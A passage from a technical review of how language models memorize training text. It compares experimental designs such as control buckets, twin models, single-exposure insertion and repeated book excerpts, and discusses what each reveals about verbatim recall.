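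Nik Khah also compared two kinds of control, using the same model and the same twelve famous lines. A test based on the model's loss scored 0.83 with edited lines as controls and 0.94 with newly composed prose, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores are imprecise with so few lines, but the higher score with composed prose is what one would expect if that prose differed from the famous lines in style.

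The same paper makes a comparison much like difference-in-differences, with two model families in place of two points in time. For each of 747 sentences, Nik Khah subtracted the loss of a Pythia model from that of an OLMo-2 model to test whether the family that had trained on more copies predicted the sentence better. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the sentence's own difficulty. For models of about 7 billion parameters, the correlation between extra copies and loss was −0.94 with each novel as a single data point, but only −0.08 among sentences from the same novel. The stronger correlation may not reflect memorization, because one family may predict Melville better than the other does for reasons unrelated to copies, and six novels are too few to rule this out. Comparing sentences within a novel avoids this problem.

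The no-anticipation assumption fails if researchers take the "before" score after exposure has begun. If a text has 64 exposures and the first ten come before the baseline checkpoint, the baseline score already includes some memorization, and subtracting it makes the effect look too small. Researchers therefore have to take the baseline before the model sees text from any bucket.

### When texts affect one another

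Random assignment makes the buckets comparable, but it does not stop training on one bucket from improving the model's performance on another. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured such effects directly in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer pairs, to estimate how training on any pair changed the loss on any other. Of the pairs, 1,000 were unique and the other 500 came in groups of five near-copies.

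Training on a unique pair lowered the loss on that pair by 1.41 on average. For a pair with near-copies, the reduction was only 0.50, because some of the near-copies were usually in the training set already. As with the Apache license, a small effect from including a text did not mean that the models recited it poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the models' answers and the true ones was 0.36 for pairs with near-copies and 0.07 for unique pairs.

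Spillover into the control bucket hides part of the effect, because both estimators subtract it as though it were general improvement. Spillover between trained buckets can exaggerate an effect. If one version of a news report has 64 exposures and another has one, the single exposure appears to do more than it does. Scores from before training cannot correct either error, because the spillover happens during training. Removing near-copies before the shuffle helps, as does putting related texts in the same bucket. Researchers who inserted texts into the pretraining data of the Hubble models checked for this kind of interference.

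Held-out scores can also get worse during training. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models for many epochs on strings from artificial languages. The loss on a left-out string first fell, as the model learned the language, and later rose, as the model memorized other strings. A growing gap between trained and held-out scores can therefore come partly from a fall in the held-out scores. If the held-out score peaks at −2.20 and then drops to −2.60 while the trained texts reach −1.50, the final gap is 1.10, but the trained texts score only 0.70 above the held-out peak.

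Ghosh and colleagues propose this stricter comparison, with the lowest held-out loss as the baseline, to measure what a model gains beyond learning the language. The estimate of 1.10 still correctly measures how training on those texts changed their scores at the final checkpoint, which is what matters for privacy. But when memorization seems to grow steadily with the number of epochs, it is worth checking which of the two curves is changing.

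### Memorization profiles of the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues used the existing Pythia models rather than training their own. Pythia's developers had published checkpoints from every 1,000 training steps and the exact order of the training data, so the researchers could look up when each model had trained on a given text. They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, each about 2,000 tokens long, at 96 checkpoints. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all trained on the same data in the same order.

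Lesci and colleagues chose the model versions trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, to reduce the risk that repeated text would distort the results. Their main analysis covers the first pass through that data, so each estimate is essentially the effect of seeing a text once. Deduplicating the training data but not the held-out data can make the two sets slightly different, which is one reason to prefer difference-in-differences here. For each model, they produce a grid, which they call a memorization profile, showing how strongly the model memorized the texts from each stage of training and how much of that memorization remained at each later checkpoint.

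Larger models memorized more and retained what they memorized for longer. The 70-million-parameter model had no detectable memorization left at later checkpoints. In the larger models, the effect of an exposure faded and then leveled off after about 25,000 steps.

The immediate effect of an exposure was strongest early in training and weakened later, roughly in line with the learning rate. By the end of the first pass, however, many of the early texts no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the most recent texts showed the largest. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns, because the large updates early in training store more of the current text, but also overwrite more of the earlier text, than the small updates later on.

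This explanation is plausible, but results from the Pythia models are not enough to confirm it. The effect of timing is real, because the data order was random and early and late texts differ only in when the model trained on them. But all the models used the same kind of schedule, in which the learning rate fell during training. A model late in training also has a lower loss and more stored text to preserve, and either could contribute to the effect. Separating these causes would require runs with different learning-rate schedules.

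Later work has also found an effect of data order. Pythia's developers had found none in their own models, and Lesci and colleagues suspect this was because of how the developers measured memorization. The choice of score does matter. For the 410-million-parameter model, the immediate effect of training on a text was detectable in log-likelihood but mostly not in token accuracy. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, then found that Pythia and OLMo models assign higher likelihood to texts from later in training. As a control, they compared two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models that had trained on their texts in different orders. The first model's training order predicted its own likelihoods but not the second model's. Biderman, who also led the original Pythia work, and colleagues now describe the order effect as confirmed.

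Memorization profiles were similar across model sizes, and the profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted much of the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model. The two smallest models were less informative, possibly because their training was unstable. Small models might therefore help forecast memorization in larger ones with less compute, but these results concern small shifts in log-likelihood after one exposure. They don't establish that a small model can be used to predict how many exposures a large one needs before it reproduces a page verbatim.

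### Averaging over 400 models

Researchers can estimate the effect of a single text by training many models on different data. Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of these documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. Its counterfactual score compares the averages for these two groups.

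Two models that differ in one document would be enough to estimate how much that document was memorized if training runs did not also vary randomly. This random variation is much larger than the effect of one document among millions, but averaging over many models reduces it. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the documents using two separate sets of 96 models, the rankings already agreed closely.

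A compromise that takes much less compute is to split the data at random into two halves and train one model on each. Each text is then in one model's training data and held out from the other's. *TRAP* notes that the difference between the two models is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect of including the text.

Memorization in the 400-model study rose with the number of epochs. For 59 percent of the news articles, the score rose at every stage the researchers checked, and no article's score clearly fell. After 60 epochs, 85 percent of the articles had never gained more than 20 percentage points in accuracy, while a growing minority had gained far more.

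This result supports the idea that repetition causes memorization, but it cannot separate the effect of more exposures from the effect of longer training, because each extra epoch adds both. Accuracy on validation text began to fall after about five epochs, so some of the later rise in scores may come from models getting worse at documents they had not trained on. Comparing buckets within a single run avoids the confound with training length, because texts seen once and texts seen 64 times go through the same amount of training.

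### Recipes, models and single texts

An average over 400 models gives the expected effect of including a document under a particular training recipe (the architecture, settings and kind of data) when the starting weights, data order and other documents vary randomly. Lesci and colleagues call this architectural memorization. The average doesn't show whether one particular model memorized the document, since that model may have trained on it early or late in its run.

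Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that even a perfect prediction of the average over training runs leaves an error for any one model, equal to the random variation between runs. More information about the data cannot remove this error. Learning what a text did to a specific model requires holding the starting weights and data order fixed and changing only the data. Their method estimates the effect of such a change without retraining. When they removed random 1 percent subsets of the data used to fine-tune a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the predicted losses correlated with the true ones at 0.97.

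This variation between runs is large for individual texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion parameters. In models with 140 million parameters, a strong membership test often had close to a one-half chance of recognizing a given training text, and a different random seed could flip the answer. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that two runs differing only in their seed agreed on about half of the examples that the test flagged. Across twelve runs, agreement fell below 7.6 percent.

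A bucket average, by contrast, describes the particular model the researchers trained, but only for a group of texts. To draw conclusions about the training recipe, they need to repeat the run with new seeds and newly shuffled buckets.

The average also doesn't show what happened to any one text. In the invented example, an effect of 0.45 could mean that all 200 texts in a bucket improved by 0.45, or that 50 of them improved by 1.80 and the other 150 not at all. In the second case, the model might be able to recite some of those 50 texts, which a copyright holder would want to know.

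Plotting each text's change in score would distinguish these cases. The changes in the control bucket show how much a text's score moves when the model does not train on it. If none of 200 held-out texts improved by more than 0.2 and a trained text improved by 1.80, training almost certainly caused most of that improvement. If a trained text improved by only 0.15, we could not tell whether training was the cause.

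## Twin models with and without inserted text

A control bucket shows how scores change on texts the model does not train on, but these are different texts from the ones under study. A more direct comparison trains the same model twice, once with a text and once without it, and scores that text in both. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built such twins from Pythia checkpoints. They concluded that verbatim memorization takes a good deal of repetition, and that apparent cases after one exposure are probably illusions.

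A few months later, Singh and colleagues reported that 70B models memorize some Wikipedia pages in a single pass. The two experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be correct.

### What a control model adds

Both twins start from the same checkpoint and continue training on the text that came next in Pythia's original training order. The control model trains on this text unchanged. For the treatment model, Huang and colleagues replace occasional examples with their own sequences, each repeated at a fixed interval. The twins also share their training settings, so the inserted sequences (and the few examples they displace) account for nearly all the difference between them.

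Unlike a control bucket, the control model gives a separate baseline for each inserted text. Its scores are also free of spillover, because it trains on none of those texts.

Twin models require a second training run. A control bucket needs only one run and gives much the same answer for an average over hundreds of randomly assigned texts. Twins are more useful when there are few texts, or when the question is which tokens of a passage a model would have predicted without training on it. If several texts are inserted together, comparing the twins does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Huang and colleagues inserted four to ten sequences per run in their repetition experiments, so the difference between the twins is the combined effect of all the sequences.

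### New text, shuffled text and the longest match

Huang and colleagues collected 100 passages of 256 tokens each from documents that appeared after the end of 2020, when the Pile's coverage stops. The passages came from Wikipedia, BBC News, academic papers, novels and code in three new programming languages. New documents can still quote old ones, so the researchers also searched for overlap with the Pile. They used an index of 50-character strings that sometimes reports false matches but never misses a real one, then checked the reported matches with a second tool. No passage shared more than 50 characters with the Pile.

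Each passage also had a shuffled version, with its tokens in random order. This version has the same vocabulary but hardly any structure from which a model could guess the next token, so a model that reproduces a long stretch of it must have stored that stretch.

A passage's score is the longest stretch of it that a model reproduces exactly from any prompt. The researchers used every run of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens in the passage as a prompt, had the model generate the next 64 tokens, and counted how many were correct before the first error. They dropped prompts that already contained the first 8 tokens of the answer, since the model could copy them.

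This rule detects partial memorization that a pass-or-fail test on 50 tokens would miss. But a 256-token passage yields about 900 prompts, and the best of 900 attempts will partly reflect luck. A score of a few tokens therefore means little unless it is compared with the control model or with shuffled text.

### Rare texts that a model can recite

Before inserting anything, Huang and colleagues looked for rare text that the finished 6.9B Pythia model had memorized. They drew a million sequences from its training data and found about 9,000 that the model could continue for at least 32 tokens. They took 2,500 of these and counted how often a short excerpt from each occurred in a tenth of the training data. For 94 percent, the excerpt occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole dataset. The other 6 percent, roughly 150 sequences, seemed rare.

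The researchers read through the rare ones and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard program code in which only a name changes, and the prompt contains the name |
| Variation | 21% | A psalm or a rule of evidence with unusual spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that count upward |
| Composition | 8% | Drug names followed by their abbreviations |

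The variations are memorized texts whose repetitions were undercounted. The model had probably trained on that psalm many times in other formats. The other types, 79 percent in all, are texts that a capable model can largely work out from the prompt. Sorting by hand leaves room for judgment, but the researchers also had a firmer test. For the examples they publish, a checkpoint from before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it or a close variant.

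Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) have since tested this more thoroughly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, found the 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences, so at least 60 percent of the completions did depend on exact copies. The researchers traced a random selection of the sequences the new models completed and found near-copies of each in the training data. When they also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, about 1 percent of the completions remained, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated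 the design with a 1B OLMo model and found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate.

Retraining is expensive, so Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a test that needs only the finished model. It divides the probability of a continuation after its own prompt by its average probability after randomly chosen prompts:

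$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{own prompt})}{\text{average of } P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{random prompt})}$$

A low ratio means that the model tends to produce the continuation anyway. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorized failed this test. Some of these may still be memorized, because a model that has memorized a notice from thousands of copies could also be likely to produce it after many prompts. In a dataset whose sequences each occur only once in training, about 40 percent failed. The other 60 percent could have been memorized from a single exposure or from near-copies, which the count does not include.

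*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often two open models reproduced the next 50 tokens of text from their training data. For text that occurred once, the rate was 0.6 to 0.9 percent. One model's rate was 0.9 percent for text with one copy and 1.1 percent for text with two to nine, as one would expect if most of these completions were guesses or came from near-copies. But only 36 texts had two to nine copies. The same model's rate was 49 percent for text with ten or more copies, based on just 26 texts.

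#### The case for memorizing rare text

In the taxonomy of *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, models recite memorized text that has many copies, reconstruct predictable templates, and recollect a few other sequences that they have rarely seen. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these categories correspond to differences inside the model. They trained small classifiers on Pythia's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The classifiers often confused recollected sequences with the other kinds but easily distinguished guessable sequences from the rest. This counts against a special mechanism for rare text. It doesn't show how many exposures memorization takes, because the same mechanism could memorize text seen once or a thousand times.

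Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, think that some rare sequences need no repetition. After excluding code and repeating patterns, they simulated how updates on a memorized sequence and on other training data would change the loss on that sequence. Updates on other data tended to undo the memorization of sequences with many copies but had little effect on sequences with five copies or fewer, which could explain how a model retains these without seeing them again.

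The evidence for this explanation is thin. There were only 32 sequences of each kind, and the copy counts again left out near-copies. The timing is also a problem, because the loss on the rare memorized sequences had separated from the loss on comparable, unmemorized ones by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. If five copies of a sequence are scattered at random over the run, the chance that any falls in the first 1 percent is under 5 percent. So most of these sequences had probably not appeared yet, and the early gap must come from near-copies or from text that is easy to predict.

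### A single exposure under controlled conditions

Counting copies cannot fully rule out that a model memorized some rare text in one exposure, so Huang and colleagues also tested for this directly. They took the 2.8B and 6.9B Pythia models at step 80,000, put a new passage into the first batch, and trained for 200 steps, testing the models every 10 steps. They did this with 16 passages, cut to 224 tokens, and with shuffled versions of the same passages.

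The models reproduced shorter stretches of text when the batches were larger. With batches of 128, the 6.9B model's longest match peaked at an average of about 12 tokens, compared with about 5 for shuffled text.

Not all of those 12 tokens are due to the exposure. Shuffled text scored about 5 regardless of batch size or model size, so that score may largely reflect luck in the best attempt. Ordinary prose also contains stock phrases that a model can complete without having trained on the passage. The overlap check allowed shared strings of up to 50 characters, which is about a dozen tokens.

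Several settings made memorization easier than in normal pretraining. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's own rate at that point. A passage supplied 1/128 of the tokens in its batch. In Pythia's pretraining, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it would have supplied about 1/9,400, or roughly 70 times less.

#### A freshly reset optimizer

The single-exposure test also used a new optimizer, AdamW, with no record of earlier training. AdamW and its close relative Adam keep two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient *g* and one of the squared gradient:

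$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Apart from a small term that shrinks the weights, the update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. On the first step after a reset, the averages contain only one batch, so the fraction becomes *g* divided by its own absolute value, which is +1 or −1. Every weight then moves by the full learning rate in the direction set by that batch, even if its gradient is tiny. In the middle of a run, gradients from different batches partly cancel, and with the usual β₁ of 0.9, the newest batch supplies only a tenth of the average. Summed over that step and all later ones, the first batch's share of the corrected *m* is about three times that of a normal batch.

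In their repetition experiments, Huang and colleagues avoided this distortion by first training the optimizer on a million examples. In the single-exposure test, the new passage was in the batch that the reset made too influential. This probably increased memorization, though the next few batches were also too influential and may have erased some of it. Inserting the passage a few hundred steps later would have avoided the problem.

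Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. Huang and colleagues attribute the delay to momentum, since *m* spreads each gradient's effect over many later steps. But a gradient has had about 93 percent of its total effect after 25 steps (1 − 0.9²⁵), so momentum alone does not easily explain a peak near step 100. The model may also have needed time to recover from the reset.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of single exposures in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, restoring the original optimizer state, and inserted passages about fictional people and places into batches of 2,048 sequences. One exposure clearly raised the probability of the inserted facts, but the gain then faded. The gain was larger in the 7B model. So a single exposure has a measurable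 effect under realistic conditions, though it falls far short of enabling a model to recite a page.

#### Does a larger batch reduce memorization?

A smaller batch seems to increase what a model learns from a single recent exposure. Chang and colleagues found a larger immediate gain when they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, but the models then forgot faster. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite overall effect. In 1B models trained on a fixed amount of compute, larger batches led to more verbatim recall, mostly of sequences with more than 32 exposures.

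These findings are compatible if a small batch makes each exposure stronger but also means more updates on other text before the next exposure. A test soon after one exposure mainly measures the strength of that exposure. After a long run with many repetitions, the slower forgetting with large batches may matter more. Correcting for batch size by a simple ratio, such as the factor of 70 above, therefore makes sense only for the immediate effect.

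### Later checkpoints memorize more

To study repeated exposures, Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of two Pythia models. They tested the 160-million-parameter model after 40 exposures and the 2.8-billion-parameter model after 20. Inserted text made up less than 0.04 percent of the training data. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of the inserted text, and the larger model reproduced longer stretches than the smaller one despite half as many exposures.

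Within each model size, all three checkpoints trained at the same learning rate, so the rate does not explain the difference in memorization between them. Later checkpoints are better language models, so they already predict more of each passage and start closer to a perfect match. But they were also better at memorizing shuffled text, where knowledge of English helps little.

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) offer a possible reason. They trained small models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, then replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The models had evidently learned something about how to memorize, which the researchers call meta-memorization. Larger models also needed fewer exposures, even though random bits contain no patterns.

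Chang and colleagues found no such improvement in OLMo, where one exposure raised the probability of a new fact by about as much in late checkpoints as in early ones. But the two studies cover different stages of training. Pythia's step 80,000 comes after about 168 billion tokens, and the earliest OLMo checkpoint had trained on about 170 billion. The ability to memorize may improve early in training and then level off. The studies also use different measures, and a model that gains the same amount from each exposure will still reach an exact match sooner if it starts with better predictions.

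### Ordinary prediction inside memorized passages

A model that has memorized a passage through repetition could have predicted some of the tokens without memorizing them. Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from 120 passages, some of them shuffled, that the 160-million-parameter treatment model had memorized. The control model, which had never trained on those passages, predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. A control bucket could not have shown this because it contains different passages.

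The researchers then copied activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading a prompt, from the treatment model into the control model. This could make the control model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful copies still worked when the control model's own weights computed that layer. The treatment model apparently recites a passage with much of the same machinery that it uses for any other text, and the stored information seems to be spread over many positions.

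At five of the six checkpoints, the models reproduced longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. Yet among the passages they memorized, perplexity fell faster for the shuffled versions. Shuffled text starts out so unpredictable that a model may still get some tokens wrong even after a large drop in perplexity. A score based on loss could therefore rank shuffled text as more strongly memorized than the original, while an exact-match score ranks it lower.

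### Can both results be right?

Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion about single exposures to models smaller than 6.9B, so it does not strictly contradict a result at 70B. But if memorization after one exposure is an illusion in one model and happens to 5 percent of pages in another, the difference needs an explanation.

| | Huang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model showing the result | 6.9B | 70B |
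| Text | New, with almost no overlap with the Pile | Wikipedia pages, almost certainly in pretraining |
| Largest batch | 128 samples of 224 tokens | 128 samples of 2,048 tokens |
| Inserted text | One passage in the first batch | About a third of samples over 50 steps (estimate) |
| Learning rate | About twice the model's own rate at that point | 2 to 20 times Llama 2 70B's final rate |
| Prompt | 8 to 64 tokens | About 2,000 tokens, if each sequence was 2,048 |
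| Score | Average longest match | Share of pages with the last 50 tokens all correct |

Batch size is an unlikely explanation. In both experiments, a text made up at least 1/128 of its batch. Each of its tokens had about nine times as much weight in the Pythia experiment as in the other, because the Pythia samples were shorter.

The scoring rules measure different things, since the average of 12 tokens describes the typical passage and the 5 percent describes the exceptions. If one text in twenty were memorized after a single exposure, a sample of 16 would contain no such text 44 percent of the time (0.95¹⁶). The Pythia experiment was therefore too small to rule out a rate of 5 percent, even for a 6.9B model. The much longer prompts in the Wikipedia experiment would also have made recall easier. Exact matching, however, can miss memorized text. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10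 to 20 percent of the sequences on a published list of text memorized by Pythia, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

The higher learning rate is more likely than dense insertion to have helped the Llama models memorize, since Huang and colleagues also found that higher rates led to more memorization. Dense insertion may have helped if models get better at memorizing with practice, because a third of the samples in the run were target pages. But the Llama models had at most 50 steps of practice, while the random-string models had 40,000 before the switch.

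The two remaining explanations, model size and prior exposure, are the most plausible. Larger models gained more per exposure in both the fictional-fact and random-string experiments. But the Pythia passages were new and the Wikipedia pages probably were not, so comparing the two experiments cannot separate the effect of size from that of prior exposure.

Memorizing something new in one exposure is possible in principle. The largest one-layer model in the random-string experiment, with only 57 million parameters, learned some strings after a single exposure once it had trained on other strings. Random bits contain no near-copies or predictable phrases that could explain this. A hundred bits is about as much information as 30 tokens of text at a perplexity of 10, so the strings are not trivially small. But Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as memorized at 90 percent accuracy, and their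 models had no task except memorizing strings.

There is still little direct evidence for large language models. *Apertus* (2025) reports no memorization of inserted book passages in an 8B and a 70B model after 1 to 128 exposures, but those models were trained with the Goldfish loss, which is meant to prevent memorization. Biderman and colleagues point out that membership inference tests on Pythia do barely better than guessing. This suggests that most training text leaves little trace, but the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters.

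#### A deciding experiment

A better test would use a 70B model and several thousand pages published after its training data ends. The researchers would randomly assign 1,000 pages to receive one exposure and another 1,000 to a control group. A third group of 1,000 would receive three exposures, then a long stretch of other text, and then one more exposure. This would recreate the earlier exposure that Wikipedia pages probably had.

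The run should keep the model's original learning rate and batch size, use an optimizer with state accumulated from earlier training, and scatter the pages through the data so that they make up less than 1 percent of it. A twin model trained without the pages would show which tokens the model could predict anyway. Scoring both the longest match and the last 50 tokens, with short and long prompts, would make the results comparable with both earlier experiments.

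With 1,000 pages, a measured rate of 5 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.8 to 6.5 percent, and a measured rate of zero would have an upper limit of about 0.4 percent. If the model memorized only the pages with a head start, prior exposure would be the main explanation. If it also memorized the new pages, and a 7B or 8B model tested in the same way did not, model size would be the main explanation. If it memorized neither group, the next step would be to repeat the run with the higher learning rate and denser insertion used in the Wikipedia experiment.

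## Book excerpts repeated up to 128 times

When researchers repeat text during a model's original pretraining, they know nearly every time the model has seen it. In two studies from ETH Zurich, researchers did this with excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, repeating some of them 128 times. In one study, an 8-billion-parameter model reproduced about half of its most-repeated excerpts almost in full. In the other, a 3-billion-parameter model could reproduce only about 1 percent of the passages tested.

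The second figure is lower partly because the model was smaller and the average includes excerpts with few exposures. The tests also differed, since the first study mostly prompted models with the opening of an excerpt and the second mostly used passages from random positions. Both studies found that whether a text appears to be memorized can depend on such choices.

### Reciting 8,000 tokens

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2 percent of the text came from Gutenberg books, and the rest was educational web pages. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and filled one training window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. The window began with a special start-of-document token.

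The researchers drew eight buckets of 500 excerpts at random and doubled the number of exposures with each bucket, from 1 to 128. This adds up to 500 × 255 = 127,500 windows, or about 1.2 percent of all training tokens. In the Llama experiment on Wikipedia pages, the share was probably about a third.

To test recall, the researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and generated the continuation with greedy decoding. They checked whether the output exactly matched the original text at various lengths, up to 8,000 tokens. The table gives the longest exact match in each bucket and the number of excerpts that reached it.

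| Exposures | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | none | none | none |
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

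Below 8 exposures, no model reproduced even 50 tokens of an excerpt. Each bucket held 500 excerpts, so zero matches mean the true rate is probably under 0.7 percent. At 128 exposures, the 8B model reproduced 248 of the 500 excerpts for 8,000 tokens each, or roughly 30,000 characters.

The study had no control bucket, but a match of that length hardly needs one, because no model could guess 8,000 tokens of an unfamiliar book. Some of the books may also have appeared on web pages in the training data, but the buckets with one to four exposures show that those copies were not enough to produce even a short match.

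Larger models needed fewer exposures. The researchers judged that substantial recall began at about 64 exposures for the 1B model, 32 for the 3B model and 16 for the 8B model. They extrapolate that a 70B model might memorize text after two or three. A straight line through the three points on logarithmic axes gives about four. Both estimates are rough because there are only three models and the number of exposures doubles from one bucket to the next, but they are consistent with the 70B Llama models memorizing about half or more of their pages after six exposures. The learning rate is less of a concern here than in the Llama experiment because the 8B model trained at a lower peak rate than the two smaller ones.

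### When scores disagree

ROUGE-L, a common alternative to exact matching, measures how much of the true text appears in the output in the right order:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the true continuation}}$$

A common subsequence is a series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the true text is "the ship left the harbor at dawn" and a model writes "the ship reached the harbor after dawn". If we count words instead of tokens, five of the seven words in the true text appear in order, so the score is 0.71. The longest unbroken match is only two words.

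Even unrelated texts share words such as "the" and "of". Pairs of unrelated continuations in this study scored about 0.18, so a score at that level indicates no recall.

Perplexity can change long before either measure of recall does. These are the 8B model's scores on 500-token continuations after 500-token prompts from the start of the excerpt:

| Exposures | Perplexity | ROUGE-L | Longest unbroken match, as a share of the text |
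|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 0.185 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 0.184 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 0.191 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 0.372 | 0.232 |
| 32 | 1.05 | 0.710 | 0.637 |
| 128 | 1.01 | 0.965 | 0.951 |

Between one and eight exposures, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 3.4, while ROUGE-L rose by 0.006. The drop in perplexity means that log-likelihood rose by about 1.5 per token, a very large effect by the measure Lesci and colleagues used.

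Perplexity and recall give different results because they treat errors differently. To calculate perplexity, researchers supply the true preceding text at every step, so one bad prediction does not affect the next. To test recall with greedy decoding, they let the model continue from its own output, so a single wrong token can lead it to a different text altogether. After eight exposures, a study that measured only recall would find almost no memorization, while one that measured only perplexity would find a lot.

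### The offset effect

In all of these tests, the prompt started with the first token of the training window. The researchers also tried starting it later, and they call the number of skipped tokens the offset. With an offset of 128, for example, the prompt starts at the 129th token of the excerpt.

Recall dropped sharply as the offset increased. In one published example, the 1B model had trained on an excerpt 128 times and received a 500-token prompt. With no offset, it reproduced the continuation almost perfectly. With an offset of 128, it got only the first few tokens right. With an offset of 2,048, it got only scattered fragments right and began producing repetitive sentences.

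The likely reason is that during training the model could always use the excerpt's first tokens to predict later ones, but a prompt with an offset leaves those first tokens out. The researchers think the model relies on the opening to retrieve the rest. They cite other work showing that models pay disproportionate attention to the first few tokens of their input.

The anchor could have been the start-of-document token rather than the book's opening words. To test this, the researchers retrained the 1B model with attention to that token masked. Recall without an offset was almost unchanged. With an offset of 50 and prompts of 750 to 1,500 tokens, ROUGE-L was up to 0.08 higher than in the original model, equivalent to about 40 more tokens. Recall still fell as the offset grew, so the opening text is enough to produce the effect without the start-of-document token, at least at this model size.

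The 8B model was no less sensitive to the offset than the 3B model, which recalled slightly more at offsets of 64 and 128. The effect also does not depend on mixing the books with web text. A 1B model trained only on 10,000 Gutenberg excerpts for 80 epochs also lost its verbatim recall at larger offsets, although it still wrote coherent text.

#### Longer prompts and deeper targets

The effect of prompt length depended on the offset. When the prompt started later in the window, longer prompts helped, but recall never matched that of prompts starting at the first token. When it started at the first token, the 1B and 3B models did best with prompts of around 50 tokens and worse with longer ones. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who found that longer prompts increase recall.

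A longer prompt also changed the text the model had to produce, because the target began where the prompt ended. A 50-token prompt tested tokens 51 onward, and a 5,000-token prompt tested tokens 5,001 onward. The later passage could be harder to recall for reasons unrelated to prompt length.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping the target fixed and extending the prompt backward. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) came close to doing so in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved a test window through whole books, prompting with the 25 to 800 tokens before each 50-token target, so nearly the same targets occurred at every prompt length. Longer prompts revealed more memorized text in Llama 3.1 70B, but the gains shrank, and many passages could not be extracted at any prompt length.

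The same study gives a reason to doubt that the offset effect is equally strong for all text. Because outsiders do not know where Meta split the books it trained on, Cooper and colleagues started a new window every ten characters. Using 50-token prompts, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. If recall had depended on one fixed opening, most of these prompts should have failed.

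Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than the models in the ETH Zurich study, but differences in how the text was repeated may matter too. A famous novel probably appears in training data in many editions and quotations that start at different places. In the ETH Zurich study, every copy of an excerpt started at the same token, so the model could always rely on the same opening. This unusual regularity may partly explain the offset effect.

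#### Repeating only the second half

However, varied openings were not enough to make text easy to recall. In another set of runs, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with passages from randomly selected books. The rest of the excerpt stayed the same in every copy, and the models saw it up to 256 times.

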